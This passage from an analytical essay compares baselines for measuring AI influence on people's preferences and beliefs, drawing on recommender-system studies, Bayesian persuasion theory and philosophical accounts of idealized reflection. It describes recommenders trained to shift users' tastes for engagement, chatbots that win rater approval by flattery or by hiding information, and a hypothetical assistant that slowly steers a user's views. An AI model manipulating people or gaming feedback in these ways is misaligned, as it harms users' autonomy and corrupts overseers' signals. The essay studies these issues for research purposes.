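| Long run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Next step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalized long-run recommender got the most engagement, but its users picked items that had negative value by both the tastes they started with and the tastes they would have developed with a random feed. Subtracting across the row gives a $D$ of about 7.6 relative to their starting preferences and 8.6 relative to the random-feed ones. With the penalty, these fell to −0.9 and 0.7. The −0.9 means that users picked items that suited their original tastes better than their current ones.

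Engagement fell by 30%, a larger drop than Carroll and colleagues' "slightly lower" suggests. The improvement in the other two columns is also weaker evidence that users were better off than it looks, because the researchers trained the penalized recommenders to maximize the sum of the same three scores they later reported. A higher sum shows only that the training worked. They also designed the simulation so that long-run training would reward manipulation, and they warn that not every real setting has that property.

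In these runs the researchers knew exactly how the simulated users changed. A company would have to infer preferences from clicks, so the researchers also trained a model to do this on 7,500 recorded sequences of ten choices. Under the model's estimates, the penalized recommender still ranked above the unpenalized one, but the unpenalized long-run recommender scored 2.05 by random-feed preferences, when its true score was −1.09. A company using these estimates would have calculated a $D$ of about 3.5 instead of 8.6. The model's error on the starting preferences was less than half as large, which isn't surprising, since the users actually had those preferences and would have developed the random-feed ones only if shown a random feed.

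Carroll and colleagues returned to natural preferences in their 2024 paper, but they used worked examples like Bob's instead of a larger trial, and they still listed work with real human data as future work. Kanwal and Tran's 2026 cap on preference change is similar to the 2022 penalty.

### Removing the reason to steer

Farquhar and colleagues use a drift baseline so that a system has no reason to change a person's preferences, not to keep those preferences close to their natural course. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what state it should be in and deliberate action can easily do harm there. A person's political beliefs might be an example.

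Ordinary training scores an action by everything that follows from it, including any reward that comes from changing the person. Write $Z_a$ for the preferences a person would have if the system took action $a$, and $Z_{\bar a}$ for those they would have if it took some default action $\bar a$. Ordinary training maximizes the expected value of $U(a, Z_a)$. Farquhar and colleagues instead maximize the expected value of

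$$U(a, Z_{\bar a}),$$

which they call a *path-specific objective*, because it counts the effects of an action along some causal paths and ignores those that run through the delicate state. $Z_{\bar a}$ is the same whatever the system does, so a change in the person's real preferences doesn't improve its score.

They illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. If training treats the person's position as delicate and assumes that they stay on the path, pushing them appears useless, so the agent goes the long way. But the agent doesn't try to keep the person where they are, and if they fall into the river for some other reason, it will take the short way. Similarly, a recommender trained on a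 path-specific objective could adapt to tastes that someone picked up elsewhere.

The designer still has to say what the default preferences would be. If the designer can't simulate a trusted default policy, Farquhar and colleagues suggest using a rule for how preferences usually develop, or freezing them at their current value, which brings back the starting-point baseline. They tested all three methods on a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grew fonder of the topics they saw. All three slowed preference drift by similar amounts compared with ordinary training, without meaningful loss of accuracy. The simulated default policy did marginally better than the other two.

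None of them stopped the drift. A recommender that predicts well shows people their favourite topic more often, and in this simulation that was enough to strengthen the preference. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that their method is safe only where preferences are *stable*, meaning that a system that has no incentive to change them is unlikely to do harm by accident. In their example of preferences that aren't stable, the content that most interests someone, given their present view of the world, might also radicalize them. A recommender would then radicalize this person even if it had no incentive to do so.

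The method is also hard to check on real people. Randomized experiments alone generally can't identify effects along a chosen path once those effects unfold over more than one step, because the same event may act both through the delicate state and by other routes. Researchers can compute the effects in a simulation or estimate them with extra assumptions. Someone also has to decide which parts of a person's life are delicate. In the news simulation, Farquhar and colleagues protected users' preferences but let the system build up users' loyalty to the service. They describe such decisions as complicated ethical ones.

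### Whether a random feed is natural

In 2022 Carroll and colleagues suggested thinking of the random feed as an approximation to having no recommender. This is an odd approximation, because someone without a recommender would search, ask friends or do something else, and hardly anyone would watch videos picked at random. In their simulation, users with a random feed also drifted, in the opposite direction from those with the unpenalized recommenders.

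A random feed's effect on people also depends on which videos are available. If video makers have spent years producing whatever the old recommender promoted, a random selection of their work will repeat much of that recommender's bias. If a platform doubled its stock of gambling videos, then by this definition its users' "natural" interest in gambling might rise.

A random feed still has some merit as a baseline. It may change people, but its items aren't chosen to change them or to keep them watching. Comparing a recommender with it therefore shows what the recommender's selection adds, with the platform and its content held fixed. This comparison answers a sensible causal question, as does the one between the steering and non-steering assistants in the invented year. Other questions call for other comparisons, and Carroll and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers who study social media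 have also used feeds that show the newest posts first, rival recommenders and no platform at all. Calling one of these baselines "natural" suggests that changes under it need no further justification, and random selection can't establish that.

The baseline also needs a starting date. Carroll and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper that earlier recommenders may already have pushed a platform's users to extremes, which a forecast that starts from the present will miss. They propose using people's recorded choices to estimate their tastes when they first joined, and then simulating a different history from there. That removes the platform's earlier influence, but not that of the newspapers, schools and advertisers that came before it.

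The omniscient user would be a more convincing baseline than a lottery. If someone had seen everything and still came to prefer gambling videos, it would be harder to blame the feed. But this user has little to do with drift, which is supposed to reflect ordinary exposure. The user is idealized as someone who sees everything, takes it all in and controls how their own tastes develop. These idealizations are close to the ones that define the reflection baseline and to the ideal observers of moral philosophy.

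The omniscient-user baseline is already a reflection baseline in most respects, though a thinly described one. Its definition gives the user "full agency", and a person who controls which tastes they acquire needs some view of which tastes are worth having. A researcher would have to supply that view to predict what the user would choose. Omniscience alone wouldn't require this, because a user could have the whole internet in view and still reason badly, give in to pressure, or acquire tastes out of laziness or spite. By replacing the omniscient user with a random feed, Carroll and colleagues got a baseline they could compute, but gave up the main reason for trusting it.

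Someone's natural drift is an unreliable standard for what a system should do, even if it is estimated perfectly. In 2024 Carroll and colleagues examined a system that serves the preferences people would have had without it. They treated both the 2022 penalty and the work of Farquhar and colleagues as similar in spirit to this system. It leaves Bob alone, even if his tastes are free to change on their own, but it pushes Derek into poetry, because he would still long to be a poet if nobody had pushed him.

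It also gives the wrong result for clickbait. In the paper's example, users enjoy clickbait at first and then become disillusioned with everything the service recommends. Users who had received only ordinary news would not have become disillusioned and would still rate clickbait highly, so a system that serves their preferences keeps supplying clickbait to people who are sick of it. In both cases, the preferences belong to someone who hasn't had the experience in question. This also limits what a good system can do, since a tutor who gives a student an interest they would never have developed alone gets no credit for satisfying it.

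### The later self who endorses the change

The best reason for letting people judge a change in their preferences afterwards is that by then they have experienced the result. Derek the poet knows what being a poet is like, and a student who has come to love mathematics can better judge whether it was worth the effort than they could when they dreaded the first lesson. A well-known version of this approach comes from the debate about *nudges*, small changes to how a choice is presented that steer people without forbidding anything. Carroll and colleagues report that the philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves" after the nudge.

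Bob's case shows the weakness of this test. Suppose the system has only one step. If it leaves Bob alone, he will rate that step 10. If it shows him a conspiracy theory, he will become a conspiracy theorist and rate the step 100. A system that maximizes approval afterwards will therefore convert him, even with no later steps in which to benefit from his new tastes. Carroll and colleagues call this standard a "carte blanche" for influence because it ignores the person's views before the change. Bob may be sincere when he says he is glad, but the influence that changed his views also produced his approval.

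Under this standard, the system's best strategy with Derek is to push him to live as a poet until just before the end and then stop. Once he gives up poetry, his old ambition returns, and he again thinks being a poet is wonderful. When he gives his final verdict, he therefore approves of all the time he spent as a poet, even though he hated it then. So a system that can change people's preferences may be able to choose which of their selves judges it.

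Carroll and colleagues see a similar problem in a common way of training chatbots, in which people read a model's answers and then say which they prefer. An answer may already have affected the reader by the time they rate it, so a model can earn a better rating by flattering the reader, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Carroll and colleagues admit that the comparison stretches the idea of preference change, since a rater's preferences may last no longer than the rating.

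According to Carroll and colleagues, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew objected to Paul and Sunstein's test on similar grounds in 2022. If a nudge manipulated people into different preferences, their approval afterwards can mislead. He proposed a stronger test, in which people must agree both before and after the nudge that it was beneficial. Bob's conversion fails this test because he objects beforehand, and constant pushing fails it in Derek's case because he objects once he is a poet. Carroll and colleagues extend the test to require agreement from every self a person might become.

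Requiring agreement beforehand can rule out help that people would later be grateful for. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on her couch. An AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want it to, but once she is energized she is glad of the nudge and wants more of them, even for times when she is tired. Her case is formally identical to Bob's, including the numbers. Yet many people who would protect Bob would be tempted to nudge Diana, because they think her energetic self represents her better than her tired one does. A rule based only on who prefers what, and when, has to treat the two cases alike. Carroll and colleagues don't insist that nudging Diana is right, since she may have good reasons for wanting to be left alone. But treating her differently from Bob requires a view about which self to trust, and that view has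 to come from something other than the preferences themselves.

Pettigrew, however, distinguishes a person's *local* utility, which reflects what they value at one moment, from their *global* utility, which also gives weight to what they value at other times. Only the global judgements need to agree. Diana may dislike the nudge now and still judge it beneficial overall, if she gives enough weight to how she will feel in an hour.

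The weights come from Pettigrew's earlier book, *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), which is about how people should make decisions that will change what they value. Some philosophers, including Paul, have argued that such decisions have no rational basis, since the standards for judging them will change too. Pettigrew responds by averaging the utilities of a person's different selves, giving some selves more weight than others. He was writing about people who choose for themselves, but his method is easy to apply to Bob. If the unexposed Bob has a weight of $w$ and the conspiracy theorist has a weight of $1 - w$, then over ten steps, always showing him conspiracy theories scores $1000 - 2000w$, and never showing them scores $1100w - 1000$. Leaving Bob alone scores higher only if $w$ is above about 0.65, so with equal weights the system should convert him.

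So the decision depends on the weights, and on whether one can compare the scores of different selves at all. If the unexposed Bob knew that his −100 would be averaged with the other Bob's +100, he would have a reason to say −1,000, and the other Bob would have a reason to exaggerate too. Carroll and colleagues point out that the two could keep doing this without limit. They think Pettigrew's framework is a significant advance, but doubt that anyone can cleanly separate the weight Bob gives his future selves from his present preferences, which may already include a horror of becoming a conspiracy theorist. They add that a person who revises the weights at every decision may make plans that contradict one another.

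Asking people before and after also gives different answers for one large change and for the many small ones that add up to it. Suppose the person in the invented year would have been appalled in January at the thought of supporting the policy at 62, but never minded a move of a point or two, either before or after it happened. A steering assistant could then pass Pettigrew's test every week and fail it for the year. Anyone using the test to judge the assistant over the year would have to ask the person in January about their December views, before anyone knows what those views will be.

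## The prior as the baseline for changes in belief

The obvious starting point for a belief about a fact is the *prior*, the probability a person gave it before seeing the latest evidence. The probability they give it afterwards is the *posterior*. The prior is a starting-point baseline, like the January preferences in the invented year. Its advantage over them is that the rules of probability fix how far a given piece of evidence should move a belief, while no rule fixes how much a year should change someone's taste for poetry.

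Economists have built a theory of persuasion on this baseline. In its best-known example, a persuader changes most of a judge's decisions without changing her average belief.

### The prosecutor and the judge

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, so the judge's prior is 0.3. She convicts if she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor can't hide or lie about what he finds, but he can choose how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask an expert. The judge knows what he chose and why.

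If he investigates nothing, she acquits everyone. If he runs an investigation that always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. But he can do better with a cruder test, which flags every guilty defendant and also three sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants it flags the 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent, and it clears the other 40. When the judge sees a flag, she updates her belief by Bayes's rule:

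$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{1 \times 0.3}{1 \times 0.3 + \tfrac{3}{7} \times 0.7} = \frac{0.3}{0.6} = 0.5.$$

That is just enough, so she convicts all 60. She does this knowing that only 30 of the 100 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions.

The prosecutor's influence over the verdicts is therefore 60 points if the baseline is no information and 30 points if it is full information. Kamenica and Gentzkow use the term *default action* for what the judge would do on her prior alone, which suggests the no-information baseline. A defence lawyer who complains that the prosecutor should have ordered a better test is using the full-information baseline.

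The test does not help the judge reach the right verdict more often. Without it, she would be right in 70 cases out of 100, because she would acquit everyone, including the 30 defendants who are guilty. With it, she is still right in 70 cases, but her 30 mistakes are now convictions of innocent people.

All this depends on the prosecutor being bound by his choice of test. If he could learn the truth privately and then say whatever he liked, he would flag everyone, so the flag would mean nothing and the judge would go back to acquitting. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to settings where persuaders are bound, such as clinical trials that researchers must register before enrolling patients. They also prove that a persuader who can't commit never gains more than one who can, so the conviction rate can't exceed 60% in either case.

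Ordinary conversation offers no such guarantee, which is a problem for researchers who want to apply the theory to language models. In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), models play the prosecutor and the judge in written language, and the researchers put the prosecutor's disclosure rule into the judge's instructions. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), the persuading model explains its own rule to the listener during the conversation, so the listener has to trust that explanation, whereas Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge knows the rule.

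It is also unclear how closely language models behave like the theory's judge. *Information Bargaining* (2025) tested five on 62 persuasion problems with known theoretical answers. Only OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 matched the theory well enough for the researchers to use them in further experiments, and even a perfect match would be little evidence of how human judges behave.

### The average belief stays where it was

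Before the judge sees the result of the test, her posterior could turn out to be 0.5 (with probability 0.6) or 0 (with probability 0.4). The average is 0.3, the same as her prior. This is true of any evidence and any rational person, because

$$\sum_s P(s)\,P(\text{guilty} \mid s) = \sum_s P(\text{guilty and } s) = P(\text{guilty}),$$

where $s$ runs over the possible results. If someone expected the evidence to make them more confident on average, they should already be more confident now.

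Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this is the only restriction rationality imposes. For any set of posteriors that averages to the prior, some investigation would produce it. The restriction also limits the prosecutor to a 60% conviction rate. Each conviction needs a belief of at least 0.5, so if the judge convicts a share $q$ of defendants, those cases contribute at least $0.5q$ to the average, which is fixed at 0.3. With a prior of 0.1, he could get at most 20%.

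So Kanwal and Tran's gap between expected states, applied to the judge's belief, would not detect the prosecutor's influence. A randomised trial that compared average beliefs would not detect it either, because judges who saw the test and judges who didn't would both hold an average belief of 0.3, even though their conviction rates would differ by 60 percentage points.

Other measures do register the change. One is the amount of information in the signal. The *entropy* of a belief $p$, which measures uncertainty in bits, is

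$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Entropy is 0 bits for someone who is certain and 1 bit for someone who thinks guilt and innocence equally likely. At the judge's prior it is 0.88 bits. After the test it is 1 if the defendant is flagged and 0 if cleared. Since 60% of defendants are flagged, the average is 0.6, so the test provides about 0.28 bits of information. Full disclosure removes all the uncertainty, so it provides 0.88 bits.

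A simpler measure is the average size of the shift, ignoring its direction. The test raises the judge's belief by 0.2 in 60% of cases and lowers it by 0.3 in the other 40%, for an average of 0.24. Full disclosure raises it by 0.7 in 30% of cases and lowers it by 0.3 in the other 70%, for an average of 0.42.

| | No investigation | Prosecutor's test | Full investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convictions per 100 | 0 | 60 | 30 |
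| Correct verdicts per 100 | 70 | 70 | 100 |
| Average belief in guilt | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Average size of shift | 0 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Information in bits | 0 | 0.28 | 0.88 |

The test that the prosecutor designed for his own benefit moves the judge's beliefs less than the plain truth would. He only needs to raise her belief in a defendant's guilt to 0.5. Any evidence that pushed her further would be wasted on a defendant she was going to convict anyway, and he does better to spread it over more defendants. A regulator who judged which of the three investigations was most manipulative by the size of the shift in belief would therefore pick the honest one.

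Changing the baseline doesn't fix this. Suppose we measure how far the judge's beliefs are from what she would believe with full information. The average gap is 0.30 with the prosecutor's test and 0.42 with no investigation, so a prosecutor who stays silent and convicts nobody now looks worst. The conviction rate does single out the test, but a researcher would think to check it only if they knew which decision the prosecutor cared about.

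### Movement and uncertainty

Squaring the shifts instead of taking their absolute size gives a measure with a useful property. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, define the *movement* of a belief as the sum of its squared changes, and its *uncertainty* as $p(1-p)$, which is largest when $p$ is one half. They prove that for a rational person the two must match on average:

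$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t (p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[p_0(1-p_0) - p_T(1-p_T)\big].$$

On average, people's beliefs should move only as much as their uncertainty falls. The prosecutor's test produces an expected movement of $0.6 \times 0.2^2 + 0.4 \times 0.3^2 = 0.06$. The judge's uncertainty starts at 0.21 and falls to an average of $0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.15$, which is also a drop of 0.06. With full disclosure, the expected movement and the drop in uncertainty are both 0.21. The two needn't match in each case, and the judge is less certain after the test flags a defendant than she was before.

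The proof takes one line of algebra. For a single step, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals

$$(2p_t - 1)(p_t - p_{t+1}),$$

and since a rational person's next belief equals the current one on average, the average of this is zero.

Researchers can detect irrational changes of belief without an untreated group by using each belief as the baseline for the next one. They don't need to know what evidence the person saw. This method would help where AI assistants are too widespread to leave a good control group.

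Augenblick and Rabin give the invented example of Abigail, whose probability that the Republicans will win the next election goes from 35% to 54%, then 78%, then 44%. Her movement so far is 0.21. A rational person who started at 35% would average 0.23 by the time the result was known. Abigail has already moved nearly that much, yet she is less sure of the outcome than when she began. But one person's beliefs are rarely enough to show that they are irrational. Augenblick and Rabin show that a rational person who starts at one half and eventually learns the answer has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 2.69. Abigail would have to swing back and forth many more times to reach that level.

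Averages over many people are more informative. Augenblick and Rabin studied over three thousand forecasters who gave and updated probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their fall in uncertainty justified, and people who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others. Errors in recording beliefs can also inflate movement, but Augenblick and Rabin calculate that the errors would have to be implausibly large to explain the whole 20%. On the betting exchange Betfair, the movement in prices came close to matching the fall in uncertainty once Augenblick and Rabin had removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

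Excess movement is evidence that people updated incorrectly, but it doesn't show that anyone caused the error. People can produce it on their own if they give new evidence too much weight or forget what they knew. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. An assistant that passed on honest news in small daily portions might therefore cause excess movement in its users' beliefs, while one that gave the same news in a single report might cause too little.

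A more serious limitation is that the test does not detect that the prosecutor chose the evidence to suit himself. His judge updates perfectly, so movement and uncertainty reduction are both 0.06. The test also misses cases where people never see an important piece of evidence, or where their source gives them reports from a world quite unlike the real one, as long as they update sensibly on what they get.

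The comparison also cannot detect influence when $p_t$ is one half, because the factor $(2p_t - 1)$ is zero and the two sides balance whatever happens next. If an assistant talked every one of its users from 0.5 up to 0.8, movement and the fall in uncertainty would both be 0.09. A cruder check of whether beliefs rose on average would detect this if the users were judging many unrelated questions.

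Finally, the method needs probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin show that if people report only their expectation of some quantity, such as next year's inflation, we can't call any pattern of swings irrational without also knowing how uncertain they were. A score for how much someone supports a policy is even less suitable, because it is partly a preference, and a person's future preferences need not equal their present ones on average. We therefore can't use the test to assess the rise from 40 to 62 in the invented year.

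### Whose prior it is

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor and judge share a prior and that the prior is right, but either assumption may be false outside a model.

Suppose that only 20% of defendants are guilty, but sensational crime reporting has convinced the judge that the figure is 30%. If she knew the true figure, the prosecutor could get at most 40 convictions per 100 defendants. Because she believes the higher one, he can use his original test, which will flag the 20 guilty defendants and about 34 innocent ones, and she will convict them all. She still applies Bayes's rule correctly. If we measure influence from her prior, the reporting contributed nothing to those verdicts, because the baseline already includes its effect.

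A wrong prior also distorts the results of the movement test. In this example the judge's average posterior is 0.27 instead of 0.3, and her movement (0.063) is smaller than her fall in uncertainty (0.074), so she seems to underreact. If 40% of defendants were guilty and she still believed 30% were, she would seem to overreact. The test therefore jointly checks whether people update properly and whether their priors were correct.

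When the two sides disagree, even the claim that the average belief doesn't move depends on who takes the average. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, describe a politician who wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new project. The bureaucrat's effort equals how beneficial he expects the project to be, and the true benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2. Their priors are very different:

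| True benefit | Politician's prior | Bureaucrat's prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Expected benefit | 1.1 | 1.7 |

The politician can expect to raise the bureaucrat's effort even though he is already much keener than she thinks he should be. She would expect a pilot study that revealed the true benefit to lower his effort to 1.1, but she can instead run one that shows only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, the bureaucrat's expectation drops to 1.5. If it isn't, he rules out the middle value and his expectation rises to about 1.83. The politician thinks the second result has a probability of 0.9, so she expects his effort to average 1.8. The bureaucrat gives it a probability of only 0.6, so he expects his effort to average 1.7, the same as now.

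Both understand the study perfectly and update rationally. By her prior, the study raises his expectation by 0.1 on average, while by his own prior it has no average effect. Which of them is right depends on how often such projects succeed, and Alonso and Câmara deliberately take no position on that. A researcher who ran the study on many projects and bureaucrats would find a third figure, based on the actual frequencies.

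The researcher would also have to find out what the priors were. People can report them in a survey, but a company with only records of what its users did would have to infer them from those records. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a persuader in this position, who sees how often past decision-makers acted but doesn't know what they believed or what evidence they had. Many different priors can explain the same record. A cautious persuader plans for the least favourable one, but someone trying to measure influence has no similar reason to prefer one prior over another.

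### When the persuader explains the evidence

The theory so far assumes that everyone agrees on what the evidence means, but real persuaders spend much of their time arguing about that. Estate agents explain why prices are high, and lawyers on both sides build their cases from the same exhibits. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) studies persuaders who add no evidence and only propose a *model*, an account of how likely the known facts would be if various things were true.

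In one example, an investor is thinking about backing an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. The investor initially considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, which makes the chance of success 50%. If one success rate applies to all five companies, the record raises this chance to 57%. The entrepreneur suggests that things changed after the second failure and that only the last three companies count, which would make the chance 80%.

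The investor accepts whichever model makes the record more likely. The probability of exactly this sequence is 1.7% with a single success rate and 8.3% with the entrepreneur's story, so the investor believes the story, even though the single rate is correct in this example.

If the prior is the baseline, the investor's belief has moved by 30 points. But 7 of those points come from the entrepreneur's record, which the investor already knew, and only 23 come from the story. To isolate the persuader's influence, we have to compare the investor's final belief with the one the investor would have formed from the same facts without the story. Information measures don't capture this influence either, because the entrepreneur disclosed nothing new. The movement test would also miss the story's effect, since the investor started at exactly one half.

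Schwartzstein and Sunderam do find a limit on this kind of persuasion. By Bayes's rule, if $h$ is the record and $m$ the model, then

$$P(\text{claim} \mid h, m) = \frac{P(\text{claim}) \times P(h \mid \text{claim}, m)}{P(h \mid m)} \leq \frac{P(\text{claim})}{P(h \mid m)},$$

because the probability $P(h \mid \text{claim}, m)$ can't exceed 1. The better a model fits the record, the less it can move anyone away from their prior. Take the judge with her prior of 0.3, and suppose her own way of reading the evidence gives it a probability of 0.75. A rival reading has to fit at least as well, so it can't raise her belief above 0.4, and she won't convict. If her own reading gives the evidence a probability of only 0.5, the right story could take her to 0.6. People are easiest to persuade about things that puzzle them.

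The limit is a problem for anyone using the prior as a baseline. When several persuaders compete, each has to offer a story that fits the facts better than the others do. A story that fits very well makes the facts look unsurprising, so the audience's beliefs end up close to where they started. Schwartzstein and Sunderam suggest this may help explain why beliefs seem so hard to change. Measured from the prior, the persuaders had little influence, but without them the audience might have learned a great deal from the evidence.

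The limit also assumes that people have a prior which the persuader can't change. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's *Online Appendix* considers a persuader who can suggest the prior along with the model. This persuader can produce any belief by telling people that it was reasonable all along and that what they just saw was bound to happen. Schwartzstein and Sunderam think this is unrealistic where people have real prior beliefs, but allow that it may describe people who haven't thought much about a question. That must include many people who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject.

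*Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) includes something similar in the theory itself. It treats *framing*, such as the words that describe the persuader or the evidence, as a message that sets the listener's belief before the evidence arrives, in a way that may not follow Bayes's rule. Suppose an opening statement raised the judge's belief from 0.3 to 0.4. The prosecutor could then use a looser test, which flags two thirds of the innocent, and get about 77 convictions out of 100 instead of 60. If a researcher asked the judge for her belief only after the opening statement, the statement would appear to have had no influence.

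### Yesterday's posterior

The same problem comes up whenever persuasion has more than one step, because each posterior becomes the prior for the next. Suppose that after the prosecutor's test, a second investigator reveals the truth about every flagged defendant. If a flagged defendant is innocent, the judge's belief in his guilt goes from 0.3 to 0.5 and then to 0. If each change is measured from the belief she held just before it, the prosecutor moved her by 0.2 and the second investigator by 0.5, although 0.2 of the second change only reversed the first.

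Averaged over all defendants, the absolute shifts in the two steps add up to 0.54, whereas learning the truth in one step produces a shift of 0.42. Absolute shifts grow when the same information arrives in pieces. Expected squared movement and bits have the same total either way. The two steps contribute 0.06 and 0.15 of squared movement (0.21 in total), and 0.28 and 0.60 bits (0.88 in total). But each step's contribution still depends on the order. If the second investigator had gone first, the prosecutor's test would have contributed nothing.

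Slow steering is harder to deal with. Suppose a person's probability that a road toll will cut traffic rises from 40% to 62% over some months, one point at a time. The squared movement is $22 \times 0.01^2 = 0.0022$, whereas a single jump would give 0.0484. Uncertainty falls by 0.0044, twice the movement, so if anything this person seems to be underreacting.

Augenblick and Rabin explain why we can't conclude that anything is wrong. In their example, a politician will win unless he makes a gaffe before election day. Each quiet day is slightly good news for him, so a rational observer gradually becomes more confident that he will win, with a small chance each day that this confidence will suddenly collapse. The toll's supporter might have been watching a similar situation, or might have had an assistant that slightly favored one side every morning. If we use each day's prior as the baseline,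 we can't tell from one person's beliefs which of these happened.

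## Idealized reflection as the baseline

It might matter less whether slow steering or quiet news moved the toll's supporter to 62% if we knew what he would think after seeing all the evidence and reasoning about it well. If he would still say 62%, at least he hasn't ended up with the wrong view. The reflection baseline extends this idea from beliefs to wants. On this view, influence is objectionable when it moves people away from what they would want or believe if they were informed and reasoning well.

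The other baselines all start from what people actually want, which may be a mistake. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Getting what she wants would not benefit her. Sobel also imagines a case in which he would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no desire to, so he would benefit from eating something he doesn't want. An assistant that told the woman the truth might change her preferences enormously, and the reflection baseline explains why hardly anyone would object.

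The philosophers who developed this idea mostly asked what is good for a person, or what a person has reason to do. Using their theories to judge influence requires a further step, from "this is what she would want on reflection" to "moving her away from it wrongs her". Lukes takes a similar step in his theory of power when he appeals to people's real interests.

### What each version idealizes

Sobel traces the approach to John Stuart Mill, who held that if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, moral considerations aside, that option is better for them. Loeb (1995) attributes the appeal of later versions to the intuitions that nothing can be good for a person unless it could motivate them, and that our informed motivations are better than our uninformed ones. *Full-information theories* combine these intuitions by defining a person's good as what that person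 would want if they knew all the relevant facts.

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), proposed a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person pictures the relevant available facts vividly, repeatedly and at the right moments, and a desire counts as rational if it survives this process. For example, someone who wants to be a barrister because of television dramas would picture the paperwork every morning for months. Brandt excluded evaluative language, rewards, punishments and anyone's prestige from the process to keep it free of value judgements.

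In Peter Railton's version, from *Facts and Values* (1986), the person has full and vivid information about themselves and their circumstances and makes no errors of reasoning. The question is then what this improved self would want the *actual* self to want. This last step matters because the improved self has different needs. A person who knew all of mathematics would have no use for a beginner's textbook, but might well want their actual self to read one. Rosati (1995) calls theories of this kind "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

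Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), adds that a fully rational person would also fit their desires into a coherent and justifiable whole. He expects everyone who did so to reach the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. Like Railton, he treats the ideal self as an adviser rather than a model to copy. In one example, a squash player has just lost and wants to hit his opponent with his racket. A calm version of him would walk over and shake hands. But the actual player would lose control if he got that close, so the calm version would advise him to leave the court.

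The most ambitious version comes from AI research. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes that an AI far more capable than people should carry out what humanity would want if people were improved in several ways. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his *volition*. The proposal then extends the idea well beyond cases where someone is missing a fact.

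- People would *know more*, as Fred would if he knew where the diamond was.
- They would *think faster*, which Yudkowsky stretches to include thinking more intelligently.
- They would be *more the people they wished they were*. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, his volition doesn't include the murder.
- They would have *grown up farther together*, because people form their views among other people and not in a padded cell.

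The AI would act only where the results were predictable enough and where different people's wishes supported one another.

| Version | Changes to the person | Question asked |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt | Available facts, pictured vividly and often | Which desires survive? |
| Railton | Full information, no errors of reasoning | What would the informed self want the actual self to want? |
| Smith | The same, plus coherent desires | What would every fully rational person want done in these circumstances? |
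| Yudkowsky | Knowledge, intelligence, self-improvement, shared growth | Where do humanity's improved wishes agree? |

In the invented year, the person would support the policy at 70 after ideal reflection. Any of the four procedures could produce that figure, but there is no reason to expect them all to give the same one. If the person knew every fact but remained quick-tempered, they might want something quite different from what they would want if they were the person they wished to be.

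### Why the ideal needs a second baseline

Suppose we settle on one procedure and somehow learn that the answer is 70. The person's actual support in December is 62, 8 points short of the ideal. We can't infer the assistant's effect from that gap, because the assistant may have brought the person most of the way to 70 or held back someone who would otherwise have reached 69.

To find out, we need the absence figure of 50. Without the assistant, the person would have been 20 points from the ideal, so the assistant brought them 12 points closer. In general, if $a$ is the actual view, $b$ the view in the assistant's absence and $I$ the ideal, the improvement is

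$$|b - I| - |a - I|.$$

When the ideal lies above both views, this equals $(I - b) - (I - a) = a - b$, and $I$ cancels. The 12 is therefore the same as the ordinary absence measure, and the ideal shows only that the change was in the right direction. Using the starting-point or drift figure for $b$ would give 22 or 4 instead, so anyone using a reflection baseline must still choose among the other three.

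The exact ideal matters only if it lies between the two views being compared, as these figures for the invented year show.

| Ideal | Gap without assistant | Gap with assistant | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 17 | −12 |
| 54 | 4 | 8 | −4 |
| 56 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 60 | 10 | 2 | +8 |
| 70 | 20 | 8 | +12 |
| 90 | 40 | 28 | +12 |

To decide whether the assistant helped, a researcher need only know whether the ideal is above or below 56.

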